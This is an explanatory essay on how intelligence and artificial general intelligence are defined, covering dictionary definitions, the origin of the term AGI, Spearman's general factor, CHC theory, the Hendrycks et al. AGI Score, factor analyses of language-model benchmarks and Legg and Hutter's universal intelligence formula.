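# What counts as intelligence, and must "general" intelligence match every human ability?

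## What the Oxford definition of intelligence says and leaves open

A common Oxford dictionary definition of intelligence is "the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills". Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build that ability, or something like it, into machines. For most of the field's history, researchers built narrow AI, such as chess programs that could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent at a broad range of tasks. Researchers disagree about how broad the range must be and how well an AGI must perform. A popular answer is that an AGI can do everything a human can do, but people interpret both "everything" and "a human" differently. Much of the disagreement stems from what the dictionary definition leaves unspecified.

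### Which Oxford dictionary

Writers often credit the nine-word definition to the "Oxford dictionary", as Pal (2020) does in *In Search of Trustworthy and Transparent Intelligent Systems*. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, more precisely cite the 2006 edition of the Compact Oxford English Dictionary, a one-volume dictionary of current English. People usually use "the OED" to mean the full Oxford English Dictionary, a many-volume historical work, so it is incorrect to cite the definition as the OED's.

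Oxford publishes more than one definition. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines intelligence as "the ability to learn, understand and think in a logical way about things", and then adds "the ability to do this well". Unlike the Compact definition, this one mentions logic but not skills. A dancer who picks up a routine after one viewing has shown intelligence by the Compact definition, but not obviously by the Learner's definition.

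The learner's dictionary is closer to the word's history. *Intelligence* comes from the Latin for "understand", and the oldest English sense in the Middle English Dictionary is the highest faculty of the mind, "the capacity for comprehending general truths". Yanacek (2024), in *Intelligence*, describes how the word became more general over the next six centuries and also picked up specialised meanings in psychology, education, security and computer science.

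Legg and Hutter's collection of 70-odd definitions shows how far the broadening has gone. Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one of them objectively correct, but they find common ground. In most of the definitions, intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with its surroundings, has something to do with succeeding at a goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. Their own measure, universal intelligence, turns this into a formula. The Oxford definition mentions neither a goal nor surroundings, so readers have to supply for themselves what the knowledge and skills are for.

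### What the nine words leave out

Most obviously, the Oxford definition doesn't list which skills count. Long division, reading a face, picking a lock and folding a shirt are all skills. Of the 18 collective definitions, only Oxford's and Encarta's include skills among the things an intelligent being acquires. Encarta's begins "the ability to learn facts and skills and apply them". The fourth edition of the American Heritage Dictionary defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the fifth, which Wordnik reproduces, has "the ability to acquire, understand, and use knowledge". Leaving out skills doesn't solve the problem, because the reader still has to decide which knowledge counts.

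Quantity covers both generality and performance. Generality, or breadth, is how many different kinds of task a system can handle. Performance, or depth, is how well it does a given kind of task. A chess program is deep but very narrow, while a person who cooks, drives and plays chess passably is broader but shallower. The two can vary separately, and any overall judgement has to combine them somehow.

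The Oxford definition has no pass mark and no rule for averaging scores, so it can support opposite rankings of the same two systems. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, each marked out of 100. System A scores 60 on all ten, while System B scores 100 on six and zero on the other four. Both average 60. If the pass mark for being able to do a task is 50, A can do all ten and B only six. If the pass mark is 90, B can still do six, but A can do none. Some rival definitions mention the level of ability, Encarta's with "especially when this ability is highly developed" and the learner's dictionary's with "well", but neither gives a threshold.

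The Oxford definition also leaves out speed of learning. If one person learns to drive in twenty lessons and another in two hundred, both have acquired the skill under its wording. The Columbia Encyclopedia's definition and a statement on intelligence that 52 experts signed both include "learning quickly", though neither specifies a speed. The omission matters more for machines than for people, since a program can practise a game millions of times, far more than a person can.

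The Oxford definition joins acquiring and applying with "and", so a system that does only one of them should not count as intelligent. The Word Central Student Dictionary has "the ability to learn and understand or to deal with problems". Because of the "or", anything that deals with problems qualifies, even if it never learned. Psychologists in the collection disagree about whether existing knowledge counts. V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed" in intelligence, while Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", which excludes what a person already knows. Ordinary usage is split in the same way. In the survey behind *Mindset Variations Among Undergraduate Neuroscience Students*, 24% of the students defined intelligence primarily as the knowledge someone possesses, and about three quarters described an ability or set of skills that can grow.

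Finally, the definition names no comparison group. Dictionary.com's entry for *intelligence* comes closest to implying that one is needed. It includes the phrase "relative aptitude", and one of its example sentences describes a chimpanzee of remarkable intelligence as a "genius" among her species. She would not be called a genius by human standards. Machines have no obvious species to be compared with, so people tend to use the human scale. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects to reporting an AI system's results on IQ tests and college entrance exams as though the system were another candidate, because this ignores the differences between people and machines. The objection is fair, but like the dictionaries, it leaves the comparison group open.

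Merriam-Webster's definition goes furthest towards measurement, with the phrase "as measured by objective criteria (as tests)". It does not name the tests.

### A calculator, a child and a chatbot

These omissions matter a great deal when we use the Oxford definition to decide whether a pocket calculator, a six-year-old child or a chatbot is the most intelligent. Suppose the chatbot was trained on a large amount of text but loses whatever a user teaches it when the conversation ends.

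| Skill chosen | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two eight-digit numbers at once | Calculator | Chatbot | Child |
| Explaining a rental contract | Chatbot | Child | Calculator |
| Learning a new card game today and playing it next week | Child | Chatbot and calculator tie | |
| Buttoning a coat | Child | Chatbot and calculator tie | |

Each of the three comes first at something and last, or tied for last, at something else, so their overall ranking depends on which tasks are chosen. The chatbot would come top on a long list of school subjects, while tasks taken from a morning at nursery would favour the child.

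The definition could exclude calculators if we insist on the word "acquire", because a calculator applies arithmetic that its engineers learned but it never did. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) makes a similar point about narrow AI in general, that the intelligence is largely the programmer's and the program only carries it out.

The chatbot is a harder case. It acquired an enormous amount of knowledge in training, and most of that acquisition was over before anyone spoke to it. It can also learn the rules of the card game from a user's explanation and play a decent hand ten minutes later, but by next week it will have lost them. Whether it can "acquire" a skill therefore depends on how long the skill has to last, which the definition doesn't specify. Somebody who agrees with Henmon will be impressed by the chatbot's stored knowledge. Woodrow's view instead emphasizes what the chatbot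 can still become able to do, and by that standard the child may seem more intelligent.

The case for the child rests on her ability to learn. Pal points out that even a baby can tell many animals apart after seeing a few pictures of each, and a person who has the idea of an animal will recognise an unfamiliar one as an animal and not a car. Pal was contrasting this with the image-recognition networks of 2020, which needed thousands of examples. The child also keeps what she learns. But she knows very little, and compared with educated adults she does badly on nearly every item one could list.

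### Where the term "artificial general intelligence" came from

The ambition to build machines with the full range of human intelligence is much older than the term "artificial general intelligence". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence", in which John McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". It also quotes a speech by Herbert Simon, published with Allen Newell in 1958, predicting that the problems machines can handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon's prediction is an early version of "everything a human can do", but it covers only what people have actually applied their minds to, a limit that later versions often lack.

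The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

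Gubrud's definition of AGI, the earliest known, does not require a system to match every human ability. He wrote that such systems need not be conscious or have any other competence that is irrelevant to their use. He expected real ones to be only roughly humanlike and to bypass human equivalence as they became more capable. Other definitions are stricter. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gubrud's definition alongside others, including one under which a strong AI would have to be conscious.

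His phrase did not catch on, and a second group came up with it independently. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, and that Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" when Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* says several researchers had decided by 2001 to write a book reviving the original aim of AI, and three of them, Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, coined the term in 2002. In both accounts the term began as a book title. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

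Two dictionaries give dates later than Gubrud's use of the term. Merriam-Webster's *AGI* entry puts the first known use of the abbreviation in this sense at 2002. (The entry's 1955 date belongs to the tax term "adjusted gross income".) Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial general intelligence* dates the full phrase to 2005–10, after the book had come out.

The editors' obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Goertzel recalls two objections to it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. The term implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also appealed because it echoed the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

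Goertzel was still uneasy about the word "general", because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". Every real system is better at some problems than others. He treats generality as a matter of degree, and in a separate paper he formally defined it as distinct from how intelligent a system is, which is a version of the distinction between breadth and depth. The name spread through the book and then through a series of conferences, but without a shared definition. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the term as having several closely related meanings but no precise one that the field broadly accepts.

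### Doing or learning, and at what scope

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts those meanings into a grid of eight cells, using two questions. The first is whether a definition requires AI that can do tasks straight away or AI that can learn to do them. The second is which tasks the AI must cover: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

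Six definitions show the range. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. Voss, in their collection, requires "the ability to learn anything". François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposes skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience, and uses human intelligence as his standard of comparison. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to outperform people at human tasks and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

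| Which tasks | Can do them | Can learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Universal intelligence | Voss's ability to learn anything |
| Anything important | None of the six | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's economically valuable work | None of the six |

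The placings are rough. Universal intelligence is on the left because Goldfeder and colleagues read it as stressing ability over adaptability, but Legg and Hutter consider learning implicit in their definition, since an agent that could not learn would fail in most environments. Gubrud's AGI belongs at the bottom left, though it partly fits the other column because he wanted it to acquire knowledge. People who think AGI has already arrived argue mostly from what current systems do across many human subjects, so they are nearest to the cell for Hendrycks and colleagues, though they set a lower standard.

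The Oxford definition does not fit in any one cell. "Acquire" belongs in the right-hand column and "apply" in the left. The definition doesn't list any skills, which makes it compatible with all four rows, so two people can accept it and still want quite different machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues considered a third axis, running from observable capability to inner experience, but set it aside because they know of no test for it that engineers could use. Their grid also has no axis for how well a system must perform. "Anything humans can do" might mean doing it as well as a typical adult or as well as the best specialist in each field, and a system could easily meet the first standard but not the second.

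## Intelligence as the mental abilities that human tests measure

For more than a century, psychologists have tried to determine which skills count as intelligence by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores correlate. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, the tests probably have something in common, and psychologists in this tradition take that common part to be intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the resulting classification of human abilities into a test for machines.

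### How Spearman inferred a general factor

Psychologists around 1900 usually chose a faculty, such as attention or imagination, and then studied what it was connected with. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, instead measured several things that people might reasonably call intelligence and used the correlations between them to decide which belonged together. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when one ranking does not help predict the other, and −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other.

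Spearman tested how well 24 children at a village school could tell apart similar pitches, lights and weights. He also collected a ranking of their brightness at schoolwork, and asked the two oldest children to rank the others for common sense outside school. At a boys' school he used examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age, along with a pitch test and a ranking of musical ability. He concentrated on the 22 of the 33 boys who were taking music lessons, because practice improves pitch discrimination and differences in practice would have distorted the comparison. The table shows their results, with the figures for school subjects averaged over the four.

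| | Another school subject | Telling pitches apart | Musical ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| School subject | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.57 | | 0.40 |
| Musical ability | 0.55 | 0.40 | |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some could have been negative, for example if boys who spent their evenings practising the piano had fallen behind in Latin.

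Suppose that each measure draws on one shared ability plus something peculiar to itself. The correlation between any two measures should then equal the product of their separate correlations with the shared ability. That gives three equations:

- school × pitch = 0.57
- school × music = 0.55
- pitch × music = 0.40

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.78, the square of a school subject's correlation with the shared ability. That correlation is therefore about 0.885, and the corresponding figures for pitch and music are 0.64 and 0.62. Three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution, so finding one proves little. The test is the correlation between two school subjects, which the calculation didn't use. It should be 0.885 × 0.885, or 0.78, and the observed figure was 0.71, which is close for a group of 22.

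Spearman made the same comparison in a different form. He asked whether the element common to the school subjects was the same as the element common to pitch and music. To test this, he divided the average correlation between the two groups (0.56) by the square root of the product of the correlations within them (0.40 and 0.71). The result was slightly over 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and he attributed the excess to chance. A second formula gave 0.96. He averaged the two results, did much the same for the village school, and concluded that the common element was identical in both groups.

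This was too confident. The samples were tiny, and in the village the correlations between sensory discrimination and intelligence averaged only 0.38 before he corrected them for measurement error. In another group of children, finer discrimination correlated with lower intelligence (−0.25) until he removed the effect of age.

The positive manifold has held up much better than his perfect correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the evidence that it recurs across tests, populations and cultures. A single factor, which psychologists call the g factor or just *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. When researchers extract *g* from two independently built sets of tests, the two versions correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

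Researchers still disagree about what the general factor, *g*, is. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity that hardly anyone disputes, from psychological *g*, a real mental capacity that would cause the regularity. Spearman believed in something like the second, a "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without it. If the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random 60 of them, any two tests will share about 36, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, although no process is general. In a later theory, mutualism, abilities help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. A general factor would appear under any of these theories, so finding one doesn't show which is right.

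### How CHC theory arranges the abilities

The correlations between tests are all positive but far from equal. A vocabulary test correlates more strongly with a general-knowledge quiz than with a test of mentally rotating shapes, which suggests that abilities form smaller clusters beneath the general factor. In 1963 Raymond Cattell published a study testing one such division, between fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is what they have learned. In a 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, John Carroll arranged the clusters into three levels. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the work of Cattell, his student John Horn, and Carroll.

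*g* is at the top of the CHC hierarchy. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, visual processing and working memory, and below those are many narrow abilities such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. Completing a number series uses induction, which is part of fluid reasoning, and fluid reasoning correlates with the other broad abilities. Someone could fail a single item because of a weakness at any level or a lapse of concentration, so testers use several tasks for each ability.

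*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a broad consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's factor at the top, and adds that the specific abilities improve long-term predictions about people's lives. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and note that publishers had aligned almost all the major individually administered tests with it by the 2000s. This alignment is weaker support than it looks, because tests designed around CHC theory will tend to produce scores that fit it. Hendrycks and colleagues also refer readers to published criticism of the theory.

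### Whether the tests cover all of intelligence

In the early 1920s, Americans were alarmed to learn from army testing that their average "mental age" was about fourteen. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned against treating an intelligence test like a ruler. He argued that nobody had isolated intelligence the way people can isolate length in any object.

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow, though people often quote it as a boast. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, because the ordinary meaning of intelligence is much broader, and he wanted only a starting point that researchers could extend as they observed more. Boring compared intelligence to an engine's power and special abilities to the machines it drives, and thought it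 foolish to bet on the power and forget the machine. The army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests. According to Boring, they had all the knowledge and skill they needed and had merely taken longer to acquire them.

Seventy years later, Linda Gottfredson drafted the broader statement that 52 experts signed. It covers reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, report that other experts have since endorsed it, but they find it unsatisfactory as a definition because it lists examples. It doesn't give a rule for deciding whether another ability, such as musical talent or tact, belongs on the list.

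In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal. His criteria included whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others, whether there are prodigies in it, and whether it has a plausible evolutionary history. He did not rely mainly on correlations between test scores. On this view, a dancer and a mathematician are intelligent in different ways, and a single score leaves out more about their abilities than it captures.

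The usual reply is that Gardner's intelligences correlate when measured. In a 2006 study, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of his intelligences, including an eighth that he added later. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all correlated substantially with a general factor, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests correlated more weakly. This supports *g* for most of Gardner's intelligences, but he can still answer that the rest are separate, since a separate intelligence should have a low correlation with *g*. Whether to call bodily skill an intelligence or another sort of talent is a choice about how to use the word, which can't be settled by correlations. Musical ability may be less separate than Gardner supposed, since it had a correlation of 0.55 with school subjects among Spearman's 22 boys.

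Robert Sternberg's theory of successful intelligence is closer to the tests, since one of its three parts is the analytical ability that they measure. The others are creative ability and practical ability, which includes the unspoken know-how that people pick up on a job. Sternberg defines success by a person's own goals within their own society. Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the evidence that practical intelligence is separate from *g* and just as important came from a small and selective set of studies. She also cited the large body of research in which *g* predicts performance across many occupations. Her criticism of the evidence for practical intelligence is fair, but it weakens less the more modest claim that know-how matters and that standard tests omit it.

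Sternberg's best-known evidence comes from rural Kenya, where he and his colleagues tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which adults there value and which the children used on themselves. In a 2001 paper they reported that the children who knew more about the herbs tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school achievement. A likely reason is that families who expected little from schooling taught their children other things. Related research found that the Luo people of Kenya have four words for aspects of intelligence. One, *rieko*, covers knowledge and skill, including what children learn at school, and another, *luoro*, covers respect and consideration for others.

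Defenders of *g* have much larger samples. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassandra Burningham reanalysed 97 sets of test scores from 31 non-Western countries, covering some 52,000 people, and found a general factor in 94 of the sets, about as strong as in Western samples. The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Warne and Burningham's result is good evidence that the skills in standard tests are positively correlated almost everywhere, but not that people everywhere would have chosen those skills to represent intelligence. A general factor extracted from one list of tests also can't show that the list is complete.

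### The AGI definition built on CHC theory

Hendrycks and 32 colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The group includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They score AI systems on ten domains, mostly adapted from the broad abilities in CHC theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total is the system's AGI Score out of 100.

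| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
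| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
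| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into smaller parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce. One sample question about hallucinations is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right response is that there was no such campaign.

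The tasks specify what a system must be able to do, so anyone can grade a system against them using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this over a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they target. AI companies also sometimes train on material that closely resembles the test questions, so graders should reword items and try similar ones. Without fixed questions, two careful graders could give the same system different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

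Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skill from their definition, including the bodily ability in Gardner's theory, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The exclusion is not quite complete, since one point is for moving a pointer quickly and accurately and three are for a natural speaking voice. But a system could score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as buttoning a coat.

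A score of 100% would mean the system had mastered every dimension in the framework. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a "highly proficient" well-educated person, and say they don't mean just anyone with a college degree. A lawyer who has forgotten all her calculus would lose two points. The standard is still far below that of a committee of specialists, because it is based on individual people and not on the combined knowledge of all educated people. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from AI that can replace nearly all human labour, which would also need physical skills.

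Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and say that other weights would be reasonable. Because the AGI Score is a simple average, a high total can hide a score of zero on one ability, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) disputes the use of a simple average.

GPT-5 scored unevenly, earning 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but only 28 of the other 70. Most of its improvement over GPT-4 was in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while its score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero.

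These scores date from October 2025, several generations of models ago. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, gives some idea of the progress since. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, but these ratings can't be converted into AGI Scores.

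AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed AGI tests. One test, ARC-AGI-3, requires systems to work out unstated goals in unfamiliar environments, which resembles the card-sorting task that GPT-5 failed. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra would probably earn the adaptation point, but the ARC-AGI-3 result gives much less reason to award it the ten points for long-term storage, which depend on remembering things after hours or days.

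Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has forecast when the remaining gaps will close. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

### Whether human tests mean the same thing for machines

A digit-span test, in which people repeat back a string of numbers, is interesting only because it predicts other things, such as how well people reason. Researchers found that connection by testing people, so it may not hold for other species. Boring wrote in 1923 that a maze or a puzzle box doesn't count as an intelligence test for an animal unless correlations establish that it measures the common factor. The same requirement applies to tests given to language models.

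GPT-5's profile shows that abilities linked in people can be separate in an AI system. A person with full marks in mathematics must have spent years storing new memories to learn it. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for memory storage, because it learned the mathematics in training, before anyone used it. This is a reason to test the abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and it makes it unsafe to infer general intelligence from a few human tests.

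Some of their tasks have no human counterpart. Visual processing includes three points for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing on a keyboard. Even a well-educated adult cannot produce such a clip unaided, so it is hard to say what matching a person would mean on this task.

Gignac and Szodorai raise the separate problem of whether the tests are new to the machine. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a system that uses computational algorithms. To measure it, the tester needs a standard task that has objectively correct answers and is new to the test-taker, who ideally shouldn't even know what type of question to expect. Good performance on familiar material is achievement or, at a high level, expertise. A student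 who memorises last year's paper and gets full marks on it has achieved something, but her mark doesn't show how she would do on a different paper.

Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that there was much better evidence for artificial achievement and expertise than for artificial intelligence, because language models train on a large share of the world's published text, including many tests. By their definitions, most of the 30 points that Hendrycks and colleagues give to knowledge, literacy and mathematics are for achievement. CHC theory counts learned knowledge among the broad abilities, so the dispute is partly the old one over whether intelligence includes what a person already knows.

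The evidence has also changed since 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model generated the proof, and AGI Society notes that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The training data could not have contained the answer to an unsolved problem, so solving one would count as success at a novel goal by Gignac and Szodorai's criterion, though only in a single subject.

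In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac repeated Spearman's exercise with 591 language models in place of schoolchildren, using 12 benchmarks grouped into four broad abilities. According to Krakauer, they found a positive manifold and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, more than is typical for people. They did not conclude that the models had general intelligence, and preferred the term "artificial general achievement", because the benchmarks relied on learned knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

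Krakauer followed the factor over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. For the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on a core set of five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those 19, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

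That figure is inflated because the models, unlike a sample of children of the same age, come from different years. Each company builds its new models to beat its old ones, so a 2023 model is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, and this alone would make the scores correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, but the factor was still clearly stronger than chance would produce. Something other than a shared ability could still explain it, since the models learn from overlapping text and companies tune them to the same well-known benchmarks.

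The "fall" in his title is a decline within shorter periods. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies had all been building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise. With only seven models in each period, the evidence is suggestive at best. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was down to 64% for models after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, too few for any test of significance.

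Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, which he reads as a sign that models trade strength in one area for weakness in another. Some of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves five remainders that sum to roughly zero for each model. If one is above zero, the others must on balance be below it. Five such remainders with similar spread will have an average correlation of −0.25 even if no trade-off exists, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative, because competition mathematics still went with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests there may be something like broad abilities beneath the general factor in models as well.

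These studies use "general" in a different sense from Hendrycks and colleagues. For a psychologist, *g* describes how scores vary together across a population, so testing GPT-5 alone could not reveal it. An AGI Score describes how much one system can do. A thousand weak programs would have a strong general factor if their few skills rose and fell together, even though each program would have a low AGI Score. A single program that could do everything would score 100%, but there would be no general factor because there would be no other programs to compare it with. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from CHC theory but do not use the general factor at the top of it.

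Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Krakauer about aids such as web search. Current systems make up for poor memory by keeping a lot of text in view at once, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give an illusion of generality and break down on work that builds up over days or weeks. For Krakauer, tools are most of what made human thought distinctive, and testing a tool-using model without them is like assessing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. Testers should exclude tools if they want to find out which abilities are inside the model, but allow them if they want to know what it can get done. For the second purpose, a zero for memory may matter less than it appears to.

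## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Tests of human intelligence start from a list of human abilities, but Legg and Hutter did not use one because they wanted a definition that would also work for a dog, a fly or a machine with no human senses. On this view, reasoning and memory matter only because they help an agent succeed. An agent that succeeded equally well by using abilities no human has would be just as intelligent.

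They also wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score compares a person with a group of other people. Machines differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and improve every year, so a score relative to other machines would keep changing. Their formula gives each agent a score that doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. It also fills the gaps in the Oxford definition by specifying which tasks count, how much each one counts and how to combine the results.

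### How the formula works

The formula for universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score of an agent, π. For each environment, μ, the formula multiplies how well the agent does there, V(π, μ), by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)). The Σ adds up these products over all environments.

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Chess, for example, can be an environment that gives a reward only for winning. Rewards take the place of instructions because many agents can't understand language, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

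V is the agent's expected total reward. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns 0.1. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" has a V of 0.5, while an agent that always guesses "two" has a V of 0.25. If the coins are biased, a different guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would eventually notice.

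The limit on total reward also accounts for speed of learning. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much early rewards matter. Legg and Hutter let this vary by environment. Because each environment's total reward is limited, it already has its own balance between early and late rewards, and the formula covers environments with every such balance that a computer could produce.

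The environments are all those a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. This covers chess, the coin game, and infinitely many environments that no person has ever faced.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a complexity of 2 bits gives a weight of 1/4 and 3 bits gives 1/8. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps Υ between 0 and 1.

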